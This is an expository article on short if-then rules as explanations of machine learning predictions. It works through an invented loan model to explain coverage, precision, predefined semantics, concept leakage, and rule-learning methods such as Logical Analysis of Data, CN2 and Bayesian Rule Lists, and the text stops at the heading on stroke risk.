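# Short rules as explanations of machine learning predictions

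## Conditions, rules and the predictions they explain

A rule-based explanation of a machine learning prediction is a short if-then statement, such as "if the applicant has a steady income and low debt, then the model approves the loan". It is meant to explain the output of a program whose inner workings people cannot follow. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives such rules for models that sorted good loans from bad ones, predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and labelled reviews as positive or negative.

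A machine learning *model* is a procedure that takes a description of a case and returns an answer, called its *prediction*. The items in the description, such as income or age, are its *features*. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces the procedure by fitting it to past cases with known answers. The result is often an *opaque model*, one whose workings people cannot follow directly, such as a large neural network or a vote among several hundred decision trees.

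A *condition* is a test on the input that is either true or false, such as "age over 40" (logicians call it a literal). It can explain something to a reader only if people have already agreed on its meaning. Several conditions joined by "and" form a *conjunction*, which is true only when all of them hold. A *rule* is a conjunction with a prediction attached. Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, writes it as A → y, where A is the conjunction and y the predicted class, and allows only conditions that compare one feature with a threshold. Two such conditions, one on income and one on debt, mark out a rectangular region on a chart of the two quantities. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, defines a rule-based explanation by a region that contains the case in question and has the same prediction everywhere inside it. Ribeiro and colleagues are less strict and accept a rule if the prediction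 stays the same for a high enough share of the region, typically 95 per cent.

A single rule can explain one prediction, such as one applicant's result (a *local* explanation), and a collection of rules can stand in for the whole model across all applicants (a *global* explanation). The collection has to stay small to be readable as a whole. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, extract lists of rules from opaque models and find that a list can run to a few hundred entries, which is too long to be readable as a whole even though each rule is readable.

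### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Take an invented loan model with four yes/no features: steady income (I), low debt (D), a guarantor who promises to pay if the borrower does not (G), and long employment (E). The model approves exactly when

I and (D or G)

holds, and otherwise refuses. Four yes/no features allow 16 different inputs. Suppose that all 16 are equally likely. Eight of them lack a steady income, and the model refuses all eight. Of the other eight, two have neither low debt nor a guarantor, and the model refuses those as well. That leaves six approvals. The model receives long employment as an input and ignores it, which a person looking only at the application form could not guess.

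Suppose the model approves an applicant who has a steady income, low debt and long employment but no guarantor. Any subset of these four facts gives a rule that fits the applicant and ends in "approve". There are 16 such rules, including the one with no conditions, and most of them would make poor explanations.

### Coverage and precision

Good rules differ from poor ones mainly in their coverage and precision. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that satisfy a rule's conditions. *Precision*, which data miners call confidence, is the share of those cases that have the rule's prediction. Some of the candidate rules for the applicant above compare as follows.

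| Conditions for "approve" | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16/16 | 6/16 |
| I | 8/16 | 6/8 |
| I and E | 4/16 | 3/4 |
| I and no G | 4/16 | 2/4 |
| I and D | 4/16 | 4/4 |
| I and D and E | 2/16 | 2/2 |
| I and D and no G and E | 1/16 | 1/1 |

The rule "I" applies to eight inputs, half of the total, and is wrong for two of them. Adding D excludes both exceptions, but also two approvals that depended on a guarantor, so "I and D" has half the coverage of "I" and a precision of 1. Adding E instead of D also halves the coverage, but precision stays at three quarters. Adding "no guarantor", which is true of the applicant, lowers both coverage and precision.

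Precision matters because a person who takes "I" as the explanation and applies it to the next applicant with a steady income will be wrong one time in four. Coverage matters because a rule with no exceptions can still be of little use. The last row of the table has no exceptions, but it only restates the application. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the whole input is always valid but carries over to almost no other case. Narrow rules are also weak evidence when people estimate precision from data instead of calculating it from a known formula. Obregon cites a standard example from decision trees in which five past cases satisfy the conditions and all belong to one class. The raw estimate of precision is then 100 per cent, but it rests on only five cases. An algorithm that searches thousands of candidate rules for the most precise one will tend to pick rules that look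 precise by chance.

Shortness matters partly because short rules are easy to read, and partly because a superfluous condition misleads readers even when the rule has no exceptions. For example, every applicant who meets "I and D and E" is approved, but anyone who reads the rule will wrongly suppose that long employment contributed to the approval.

The three aims conflict because raising a rule's precision usually takes extra conditions, and a new condition can only remove cases from the rule. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) measured this trade-off on census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran the Anchors algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues on 100 cases and raised its precision target from 0.80 to 0.95. The average rule grew from 1.62 conditions to 2.66, and its coverage fell from 23.4 to 17.4 per cent. Measured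 precision rose from 0.887 to 0.930, short of the new target.

That trade-off applies when conditions are added to a single rule. A long rule can still cover more cases than a different, shorter one. In the loan model every condition halves the coverage, but in real data some conditions hold for nearly everybody and barely reduce it. State and colleagues also tested their own tool, which takes its rules from a small decision tree trained to imitate the model. With the lower target of 0.80, its rules averaged about three conditions, yet covered 61 per cent of cases with a precision of 0.964. However, it found no sufficiently confident rule for 19 of the 100 people, whereas Anchors always returned one.

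Real credit rules can be nearly as tidy as "I and D". Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for rules that explain a single credit-risk prediction and hold without exception in the past data. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes a rule their method found in records from the credit-scoring company FICO. The rule requires an external risk estimate of at most 63 and an average credit history of at most 48 months. The model predicted default for all 594 people in the records who met both conditions. The number of conditions a rule needs also depends on where the case lies. For a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the prediction "bad loan". One "good loan" prediction in the middle of the range needed two conditions,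 a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

For a global explanation, coverage is measured over all the rules together. In the loan model, two rules, "I and D" and "I and G", cover all six approvals, and two more, "no I" and "no D and no G", cover the ten refusals. In larger problems, a few rules rarely cover every case. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) describes recent algorithms whose rule sets predict very accurately, although their rules often cover less than 10 per cent of cases. The remaining cases fall under a default rule, "in all other cases, predict this", which does not explain the prediction.

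Both numbers depend on who is in the population. Suppose the loan model stays the same, but nine applicants in ten have low debt, half have a guarantor, and the features are independent. Only one applicant in twenty now lacks both, so the precision of "I" rises from 0.75 to 0.95. An algorithm with a threshold of 0.95 would now accept "I" as an explanation. The precision of "I and D" is 1 in either population.

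The formulas also differ in what they count as a correct prediction. Obregon's formula compares a rule with the true classes in the data, whereas the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues compares it with the model's own output. The results can differ considerably when the model makes mistakes, and the second formula is the relevant one for explaining the model's behavior. The figures in the table are of this second kind, so they concern the loans the model approves, whether or not those loans are repaid.

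### Rules and feature weights

The most common alternative to a rule is a list of weights, one per feature, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that produce such lists. LIME, one of the best known, makes many small variations on the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting variations close to the original more heavily.

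A simple version of this is easy to compute for the loan applicant. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the weighted sum that comes closest to the model over all 16 inputs gives the applicant's steady income a weight of +0.75, low debt +0.25, the missing guarantor −0.25 and long employment 0. These weights rank the features, which no single rule does. They also show which features count for or against approval, and that long employment is irrelevant.

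Suppose a second applicant differs from the first only in having high debt. The weights now add up to 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the first applicant. The largest weight is still included and the total is still positive, but the model rejects the application. Any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.75 would make the weighted sum agree with the loan model on every input, but the list of weights does not include a cut-off. With an opaque model, there is generally no cut-off that works everywhere, because the sum is a fair approximation only near the original case. A reader cannot tell from the weights how near a case must be, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues call unclear coverage. In their example, LIME explains a model's classification of the review "This movie is not bad" by giving "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would expect the opposite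 of what the model does.

The rule "I and D" applies only to applicants who meet both conditions. The second applicant fails one of them, so a careful reader draws no conclusion from the rule. This is correct, because the model refuses this applicant but would approve the same person with a guarantor, and the rule covers neither case.

Different methods also give different weights for the same prediction. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, measures how far revealing each of the applicant's features moves the expected prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. For the loan applicant, this gives about +0.42 for steady income, +0.29 for low debt, −0.08 for the missing guarantor and 0 for long employment. The order is the same as before, but steady income now weighs about one and a half times as much as low debt instead of three times.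 Both lists are calculated correctly, but the methods define importance differently. On larger models, even the order changes. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods over four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Rules are not unique either. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) compare three explanations of one German credit applicant. LIME gave a list of weights. Anchors gave a rule with two conditions, a critical credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. LORE, their own group's method, gave a rule with four: a critical credit history, a credit amount of at most 836, home ownership, and no other debtors. The two rules lead to the same decision but share only one condition. Both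 can be sound, just as "I and D" and "I and G" are both sound for an applicant with low debt and a guarantor. Unlike the weights, each rule can be checked on its own by collecting cases that satisfy it and counting the exceptions.

### Three claims in one rule

People tend to infer too much from such a count. A reader may take "if steady income and low debt, then approve" as any of three claims, each needing a different kind of evidence.

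The weakest claim is that the conditions and the prediction occur together. A conjunction of conditions that regularly accompanies some outcome or prediction is a *pattern*. We evaluate a pattern by how often it holds and in which population, using coverage and precision.

A stronger reading is that the conditions guarantee the prediction, so that no possible input breaks the rule, whatever the applicant's other features are. The model's formula shows that this is true of "I and D". Some inputs do break the rule "I", even in the population where its precision is 0.95. The FICO rule has no exception among 594 people, which is strong evidence of a pattern but doesn't prove that the rule will hold for the next person.

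On the third reading, a rule says that bringing about its conditions will change the outcome in the world outside the model. A rule with that meaning is a *causal rule*. For example, paying off an applicant's debts might make the person more likely to repay the new loan, or low debt might merely accompany careful habits that would have led to repayment anyway. Counting approvals cannot show which is true. Ming and colleagues illustrate the if-then form with "if my knees hurt, then rain", to which they attach a probability of 0.9. That rule may predict rain very well, but hurting one's knees would not bring rain. It is much easier to mistake a pattern for a cause with loans, and the mistake can matter in court. Pedreschi and colleagues name discrimination lawsuits as a setting where correlation is not enough.

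## Fixing the meaning of the symbols in advance

Counting the exceptions to "if steady income and low debt, then approve" requires a way to tell who has a steady income. One lender may require a permanent contract and another twelve months of payslips, so they can find different precisions for the same rule and the same model.

A symbol has *predefined semantics* when people settled its meaning before anyone produced the explanation. A meaning here is a test that comes out true or false for any input. Let m(x) be the result of the readers' test on input x, and let d(x) be the value that the system records or detects. The definition requires both agreement and truth. Agreement means that all readers of the explanation had the same m beforehand. Truth means that d(x) = m(x), so when the explanation applies the symbol to an input, the input passes the test.

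A symbol can meet one demand and fail the other. A program may compute "factor 7 is high" correctly even though readers have no test for factor 7. Another program may wrongly use the word "wing", which everyone understands, in its explanation of a photograph of a bus. A symbol can also meet both demands and still be irrelevant to the prediction, as "long employment" is in the loan model.

### Recorded facts

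The simplest symbols are entries in a record, such as "has a guarantor". Whoever designs the form decides what each entry means. A reader who defines the term differently will misunderstand the entry, and the entry itself may be wrong.

Wrong entries can make a rule less reliable without showing up as exceptions. Suppose the loan records are wrong about steady income for one applicant in ten, at random, and right about everything else. The rule "I and D" still has no exceptions in the records, because the model reads those same records. But of the people who really have a steady income and low debt, one in ten has a record without the income, and the model refuses them, so the rule holds for only 90 per cent of the people who meet its conditions.

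A postcode that stands in for income is a harder case. A lender's model might approve exactly the applicants from one district, where half of all applicants live. In that district, 80 per cent of applicants have a steady income, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. "Lives in the district" meets both demands, because everyone can apply the test and the addresses are correct. The rule "lives in the district, therefore approved" has a precision of 1. If an analyst rewrites it as "steady income, therefore approved" because the postcode seems to be really about income, precision drops to 0.8, and the rule no longer shows that applicants with a steady income are refused if they live elsewhere. The postcode therefore has predefined semantics only as a postcode, not as a measure of income.

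### Numbers cut at thresholds

In the loan model, "low debt" means debt below some limit. If the bank's written policy sets that limit at $10,000, the number may be arbitrary, but it is public and was set before the explanation. Analysts often set the limit by rank instead, for example by calling the lower half of applicants "low debt", so the same $9,000 can be low in one bank's data and high in another's. Another shortcut is to rescale a quantity so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1, and set the limit at 0.5, but then a single applicant with an enormous debt can move the limit.

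Many algorithms choose the threshold themselves. Suppose the model approves everyone in a sample with debts of up to $9,000 and refuses everyone with debts of $11,000 or more, and nobody's debt falls in between. Every threshold between those two amounts gives the same coverage and precision on this sample. An algorithm that takes the midpoint will print "debt below $10,000", and a reader may mistake the round number for a policy.

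A condition that tests whether debt is below a given dollar amount still has predefined semantics, even though the algorithm chose which test to use. People already agree on what a dollar of debt is and what "below" means, so any reader can apply the test to a new applicant. This holds only while the number stays visible, because if the software prints "low debt" instead, readers will supply their own cut-offs.

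Thresholds also discard information. An applicant who owes $9,999 and one who owes nothing satisfy the same condition. If a model treats them differently, no rule with this condition can express the difference.

### Terms from a knowledge graph

Some models take inputs with no readable features. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, give the example of a program that takes a recording of a cough and predicts whether the patient should seek medical advice. A rule about sound frequencies would be useless to a doctor. Their method instead describes the recordings in terms taken from a *knowledge graph*, a database of things and the relations between them. The graph comes with an *ontology*, a set of general statements about the terms, such as "a dry cough is a cough". The specialists who maintain the vocabulary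 fix the meanings of its terms. SNOMED-CT, for example, provides standard clinical terms, and WordNet arranges English words from specific to general.

The example has five patients. Patient 1 has a sore throat, patient 2 has dyspnoea (shortness of breath), and patient 3 has both. Patient 4 has a sore throat and a dry cough, and patient 5 has a sore throat and a loose cough. The program recommends medical advice for patients 3, 4 and 5. An explanation is a *conjunctive query*, a database search for every item that meets several conditions at once. A good query returns the patients the program picked out.

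The method first writes out everything the ontology implies. For example, a dry cough is a cough, and both cough and dyspnoea are lung findings. This gives each of the three selected patients a complete description, which serves as the most specific query that returns that patient. The algorithm compares the descriptions in pairs, counting the labels and links in each that have no counterpart in the other. It then merges the most similar pair by keeping what they share. Patients 4 and 5 differ least, and merging their descriptions gives "sore throat and cough". Merging this with patient 3's description gives "sore throat and lung finding". For n selected cases, there are n − 1 merged queries, some narrow and some broad. Finally, the algorithm runs these queries on the whole database and counts the results.

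| Query for "seek advice" | Patients returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| sore throat and lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cough | 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| dyspnoea | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

*Recall* is the share of cases with the prediction that also match the rule. The term "lung finding" comes from the ontology and doesn't appear in any patient's notes. Without it, no single query in this vocabulary would fit all three patients and exclude the other two. Liartis and colleagues prove that if some query returns exactly the selected cases, the exact version of the merging step finds one. A faster version, for richer descriptions, has no such guarantee. They call a rule correct if every case its query returns has the predicted class, so correctness covers only the cases in the database.

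Their most telling test used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects with a deliberately misleading pattern in the training data. Pictures of the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always gray in the training pictures but can have any color in the test pictures. A neural network trained on this set recognized only 118 of the 750 test pictures of that class. It assigned 125 pictures to the class in total, and the method looked for rules that fit those. The rule it found, "a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object", matched 83 of them and no pictures that the network had put elsewhere. Dropping the metal object raised this to 93, still with no false matches. Dropping "gray" instead produced a rule that matched 108 pictures the network had put in the class and 547 it had put elsewhere. The rules exposed the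 network's reliance on gray, but only because their vocabulary included colors.

An earlier version of the method also did better on these pictures than two systems that need their data in a table. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022) measured *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the rules and the model agree. Four of their rules reached 85 per cent. Skope-Rules needed 20 rules to reach 77 per cent, and RuleMatrix, the system of Ming and colleagues, reached 58 per cent with 42. The comparison favors the graph method somewhat, since the team curated the 100 pictures and had to flatten each one into a row for the other systems. On data already in a table, descriptions of 4,000 mushrooms, the later version and RuleMatrix both matched the model perfectly. But the graph method's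 rules averaged 14.2 conditions, compared with 1.4 for RuleMatrix, because the method starts from complete descriptions and leaves in many superfluous conditions.

Rules about photographs can use terms whose meanings are fixed in advance but unclear to readers. Liartis and colleagues studied a scene-labelling network using 273 photographs labelled "desert road" or "desert sand". The rule that best matched "desert road" was "contains an animal", with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. For "desert sand" it was "contains a road and an instrumentality", with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.56. Maps of the image regions that drove the predictions supported both associations, and the team suspects that some training pictures were mislabelled. The finding is useful, but few readers could tell what counts as an "instrumentality", WordNet's word for a broad class of man-made things that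 includes vehicles.

Inconsistent annotation makes the rules unreliable. Dervakos and colleagues obtained the rule "nose, plant and ear, therefore wild animal" for one network and traced it to photographs in which annotators had only sometimes marked noses and ears. Missing entries are a related problem. A patient with no record of dyspnoea may have it without anyone having noticed, so the method does not treat a missing entry as a "no". This works less well for handwritten digits, because a 1 differs from other digits mainly by the strokes it lacks. The best exception-free rule for the digit 1 covered two of 30 images.

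A large vocabulary also makes it likely that some rules will fit by chance. The desert photographs came with 1,155 terms for things and 226 for relations, far more than the number of pictures. One rule without exceptions required a field, a natural object, a giraffe, a body part and a woody plant, and it covered 16 pictures. Liartis and colleagues warn that such rules may not hold for new cases, and that even a good fit cannot prove the network uses the terms. If every patient with a sore throat happened to have a short recording, their method could not show which of the two the network used.

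### Formulas over detected concepts

Describing every picture by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers train neural networks to detect the symbols. Annotators fix the meaning of each symbol by labelling examples, such as birds with and without a hooked beak, and a detector learns to reproduce the labels. For a new picture, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The same method works for text if annotators label passages as, for example, polite or rude. Whether a rule describes a picture or passage correctly then depends on the detector's accuracy, and errors accumulate when the rule joins several concepts with "and". If a detector is right about each of five concepts 95 per cent of the time, independently, it is right about all five only 77 per cent of the time.

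Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, build a classifier on top of such scores and extract a logical formula from it. The difficulty is that a network normally uses all its inputs a little, which would make the formula far too long. Their remedy is to make the concepts compete. For each concept j, the method adds up the absolute values of the weights that lead from it into the network. Call the sum γⱼ. It then converts the sums into shares,

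αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ),

where a smaller value of the setting τ gives the leading concepts a larger share. Dividing every share by the largest gives each concept an importance between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the concept's score by it. During training, the network pays a penalty proportional to the *entropy* of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, on top of the usual penalty for wrong answers. Entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal, so training favors networks that rely on few concepts.

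The four loan features can serve as the concepts. Suppose that training ends with sums of 3 for steady income, 2.5 each for low debt and guarantor, and 0.5 for long employment, with τ = 1. The shares are about 0.44, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.04, and the importances 1, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.08. The method keeps concepts with an importance of at least 0.5, so long employment drops out. It then rounds each case's scores to 0 or 1 at the same cut-off, does the same with the network's output, and lists the results in a table. If the network has learned the loan model, three combinations lead to approval:

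(I and D and G) or (I and D and no G) or (I and no D and G).

Standard simplification turns this into "(I and D) or (I and G)", which is the model's own formula. In practice, the method adds the most common combinations first and stops when accuracy on held-out cases no longer improves. The explanation for a single applicant is less satisfactory because it lists every concept the method kept. The applicant with low debt and no guarantor gets "I and D and no G", although the missing guarantor did not contribute to the approval.

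Barbiero and colleagues tried the method on four tasks: predicting who survives intensive care, telling electoral democracies from other regimes, sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and identifying 200 bird species from 312 annotated attributes. They limited the decision trees to rules of comparable length. Consistency measures how far the formulas from five training runs use the same concepts. All figures are percentages.

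| Task | Accuracy, entropy method | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, ordinary network | Fidelity of formulas | Consistency of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
| Democracies | 94.5 | 85.6 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| Odd or even | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Birds | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 35.5 |

The method is almost as accurate as an ordinary network, and on two tasks it is far more accurate than the tree. The formulas are a weaker result. In intensive care, they disagree with the network about one patient in five. The bird figure may overstate how well the formulas match the network, because if agreement is counted species by species, a formula that is never true would agree with an accurate network about 99.5 per cent of the time. Low consistency is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about birds or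 patients. The concepts keep their meanings from run to run, but which of them appear in the explanation depends heavily on the run. Only the digit task gave a stable and fully correct formula, and its concepts were the ten digits, so the formula just defines odd and even.

Other researchers fit similar formulas to single neurons and attention features inside a network, where no annotator has labeled what each neuron or feature should respond to.

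### When a score carries more than its name

Rounding the concept scores leaves out of the formula some of the information the classifier receives. Barbiero and colleagues note that two cases with concept scores of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1). Their explanations are then identical, although the network received different numbers and may have treated the cases differently. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting such a concept into finer ones.

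A concept detector's scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, a "wing" detector might give about 0.9 for gulls and 0.7 for sparrows. Both birds have wings and both scores round to 1, so the symbol is true for both. A classifier that sees the raw scores can still tell the species apart from the wing score alone. This is called *concept leakage*, meaning that the score carries information that is not part of the concept's meaning. Training the detector and the classifier together encourages leakage, because any shift in the wing score that helps identify the species lowers the penalty for wrong answers.

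One way to measure leakage is to replace the scores with people's own yes-or-no labels and see how much accuracy the classifier loses. In the example, with 100 gulls, 100 sparrows and "has a wing" as the only concept, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 50, because every bird has a wing. Rounding the scores before they reach the classifier would prevent this leakage, but a detector can also leak through its mistakes, for instance by reporting "no wing" for every sparrow. Comparing the detector's output with people's labels would reveal those mistakes.

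Even perfectly clean concepts do not guarantee that a rule explains a prediction if information can bypass them. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects concepts and also learns a small set of rules, each a conjunction of conditions on those concepts. For each image, a neural network picks one rule, and the system checks it against the detected concepts. If the rule holds, the answer is yes. But the network that picks the rule sees the raw image, and the paper proves that it can produce either answer for any image, whatever concepts are detected. Three rules suffice: one with no conditions, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. The network can get a yes by picking the first rule. To get a no, it can pick the second if any concept is missing and the third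 otherwise. The concepts can therefore be accurate and the rule correctly evaluated even when the answer was determined by the network's choice of rule.

Debot and colleagues present the proof as an advantage, since it means the system need not lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. They also acknowledge that the selector can become a mere stand-in for the answer, and they train the system to prefer rules that resemble the concepts found in the images. The design does allow a check before deployment. If every rule for "apple" in the book contains "not blue", the system will never answer "apple" when the blue detector is on, whichever rule the network picks. This guarantee covers blue objects only as far as the detector identifies them correctly.

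### Whether human words are enough

So far the symbols have come from people, and the question was how well systems apply them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, argue that this starting point is mistaken. They reason that people and machines have different concepts, and that understanding a machine is a communication problem in which people must be able to refer to the machine's concepts, control them, and convey their own. They conclude that existing vocabulary cannot do this and that people need new words. This conclusion also requires the premise that existing words, even in combination, do not pick out machine concepts precisely enough. On their account, a good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

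The first premise is plausible. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on this paper and on later work by Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim, notes that language models form their concepts from trillions of words of text and varied training signals. The premise about combinations of words is much harder to establish. As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues taught language models one new word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. Length and variety are human concepts with ordinary names, so the experiments show that a new word can be a good control, but not that English has no description for what it controls.

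In later, more relevant work, the researchers added a new word to Google's small language model Gemma-3-4B. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples paired requests that used the word to describe the desired answer with very terse, one-sentence responses. When they asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". This looked like a failure until they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe and got little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same clipped tone. The effect partly carried over to a much larger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro.

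"Lack" supports the definition of predefined semantics because the word works reliably enough for the model but fails completely for the reader. A rule beginning "if the answer is lack, then …" would mislead everyone who knows English. But the case also counts against the strong conclusion, since "terse" and "clipped" describe the style quite well, and the model itself could explain a new word in whole paragraphs of ordinary English. The blog post notes that nobody yet knows when such self-descriptions succeed, and suggests that success may be less likely for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

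Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people and AI systems should communicate in human symbols, whether or not machines think in such symbols internally. People give instructions and advice in terms they already have, and they need explanations in the same terms to act on them. In the system of Debot and colleagues, for example, an expert can write a rule into its rulebook or forbid a concept from appearing in a rule. Neither would be possible if only the machine could apply the symbols.

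The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a need for shared symbols is not evidence that the existing ones describe a model completely. In the CLEVR-Hans3 test, plain words such as "gray" and "cube" exposed the network's main error, but the best rule without exceptions left 32 of the 125 pictures unexplained. New words could help explain the rest if people learn them first. Doctors can use a rule containing "dyspnoea", which was once a new word too, because they learned to recognize the condition before any program used the term.

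## Systems that learn rules from data

Some models need no separate explanation because they already consist of rules. When such a model classifies an applicant, the rule whose conditions the applicant meets both produces and explains the prediction, so the explanation is sure to match the model. However, a model this simple may not predict well, and a rule may mean something different when read apart from the rest of the model.

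### Patterns in a table of six cases

Logical Analysis of Data is one of the oldest methods of this kind. Hammer outlined it in a lecture in 1986, and Crama, Hammer and Ibaraki published it in 1988. *Recent Advances in the Theory and Practice of Logical Analysis of Data* (Lejeune, Lozin and colleagues, 2018) retells an example from the 1988 paper, in which a physician wants to know which foods give a patient headaches. The patient keeps a diet record for a week. On two of the three headache days he ate food 2 without food 1, and on the third he ate food 4 without food 6. He ate neither combination on the four days without a headache.

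Each combination is a pattern as defined in this method, a conjunction that is true of at least one positive case (here, a headache day) and no negative case. The same definition applies to loans. Suppose a lender's files contain six applications, all decided by the loan model.

| Case | Steady income (I) | Low debt (D) | Guarantor (G) | Long employment (E) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | approved |
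| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | approved |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | approved |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | refused |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | refused |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no | refused |

A pattern is *prime* if it cannot be shortened by even one condition without letting in a refused case. It is *strong* if its support in the data cannot be extended, meaning that no other pattern covers all the same approved cases and at least one more.

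Chambon, Lardeux and colleagues, in *Accelerated Algorithm for Computation of All Prime Patterns* (2019), describe a standard way to find every prime pattern by starting with single conditions and adding one at a time. The loan table allows eight single conditions, counting negative ones such as "no guarantor", and none of them is a pattern. "No steady income" matches no approved case, so the algorithm discards it and every set that contains it. The other seven match both approved and refused cases, so adding a condition might turn them into patterns. They form 18 pairs, of which five are patterns, four match no approved case, and nine still match both kinds of case. Only two sets of three conditions can be built entirely from those nine pairs. Both still match a refused case, and no set of four is left to try.

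| Pattern for "approve" | Cases covered | Prime | Strong | Precision over all 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and D | 1, 2 | yes | yes | 4/4 |
| I and G | 2, 3 | yes | yes | 4/4 |
| I and E | 1, 2 | yes | yes | 3/4 |
| G and E | 2 | yes | no | 2/4 |
| G and no D | 3 | yes | no | 2/4 |
| I and D and E | 1, 2 | no | yes | 2/2 |

The last column uses the model's formula, which someone with only the six files would not have. All five prime patterns have no exceptions in the files, but only two have none in the model. In the table, "I and E" looks exactly as good as "I and D" because cases 1 and 2 have both low debt and long employment. One refused applicant with a steady income, long employment, high debt and no guarantor would eliminate "I and E".

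Real data contain errors, so if patterns are allowed no exceptions, only those that cover very few cases remain. Lejeune and colleagues therefore allow a pattern to cover a few negative cases and report its *homogeneity*, which is the same as precision in the first section.

### Learning one rule at a time

The CN2 algorithm, which Clark and Niblett published in 1989, builds a model one rule at a time, without first listing all the patterns. It searches for the best rule, adds it to a list, deletes the cases the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. Each search begins with single conditions, keeps a limited number of the most promising conjunctions, and extends those by one condition at a time. A rule predicts the most common class among the cases it covers, so it may have exceptions, but it has to pass a statistical test against chance.

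On the six loan cases no rule could pass such a test, so leave it out. Let the best rule be the one with the fewest exceptions, then the most cases, then the fewest conditions. The first winner is "if not I, refuse", which covers cases 5 and 6. Among the four remaining cases, "D", "G" and "E" each cover two approvals and no refusal, so they tie. If the algorithm takes D, cases 3 and 4 remain. They differ only in the guarantor, and the finished list is:

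if not I, refuse; else if D, approve; else if G, approve; else refuse.

This list agrees with the loan model on all 16 inputs, partly by luck. If the algorithm had broken the tie in favor of E, the list would still have fitted all six cases but would have been wrong for two of the 16 inputs. CN2 is also *greedy*, meaning that it never replaces an early rule that later turns out badly.

### Frequent conjunctions as raw material

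Many later methods first collect a large set of candidate conjunctions, then decide which to use and in what order. They usually collect the candidates with *frequent-pattern mining*, which finds every conjunction that holds for at least a chosen number of cases. The search is fast because adding a condition can never make a conjunction hold for more cases, so once a conjunction is too rare, the algorithm can skip every longer conjunction that contains it.

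If only "yes" conditions count and the minimum is three cases, mining the loan table produces I, D, G, E and one pair, "D and E". Lowering the minimum to two adds "I and D", "I and G", "I and E", "D and G" and the triple "I and D and E". Mining does not use the lender's decisions. "D and E" is the most frequent pair, but the lender refused one of the three applicants who meet both conditions. The second step finds which conjunctions are predictive.

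*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that assigns a probability to every possible list of rules. It multiplies the probability of the observed outcomes if the list were true, which is higher for lists that separate the classes well, by a *prior*, the list's probability before anyone looks at the outcomes. The prior favors short lists with short rules. The prior probability that a list has m rules is proportional to λᵐ/m!, where λ is roughly the number of rules the user wants. With λ = 3, a length of ten rules starts out about 277 times less probable than a length of three, so the data must provide strong evidence for the extra rules.

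There are far too many lists to score them all, so the algorithm starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving, inserting or removing a rule. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits lists in proportion to their probability. Letham and colleagues print a highly probable list of about average length from those visited, because the single most probable list tends to be too short.

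Each rule predicts the risk of stroke instead of a yes or no. If a rule covers n patients, of whom s had a stroke, the estimated risk is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if a rule covers five patients and all five had a stroke, the estimate is 86 per cent instead of 100.

### A learned list for stroke risk

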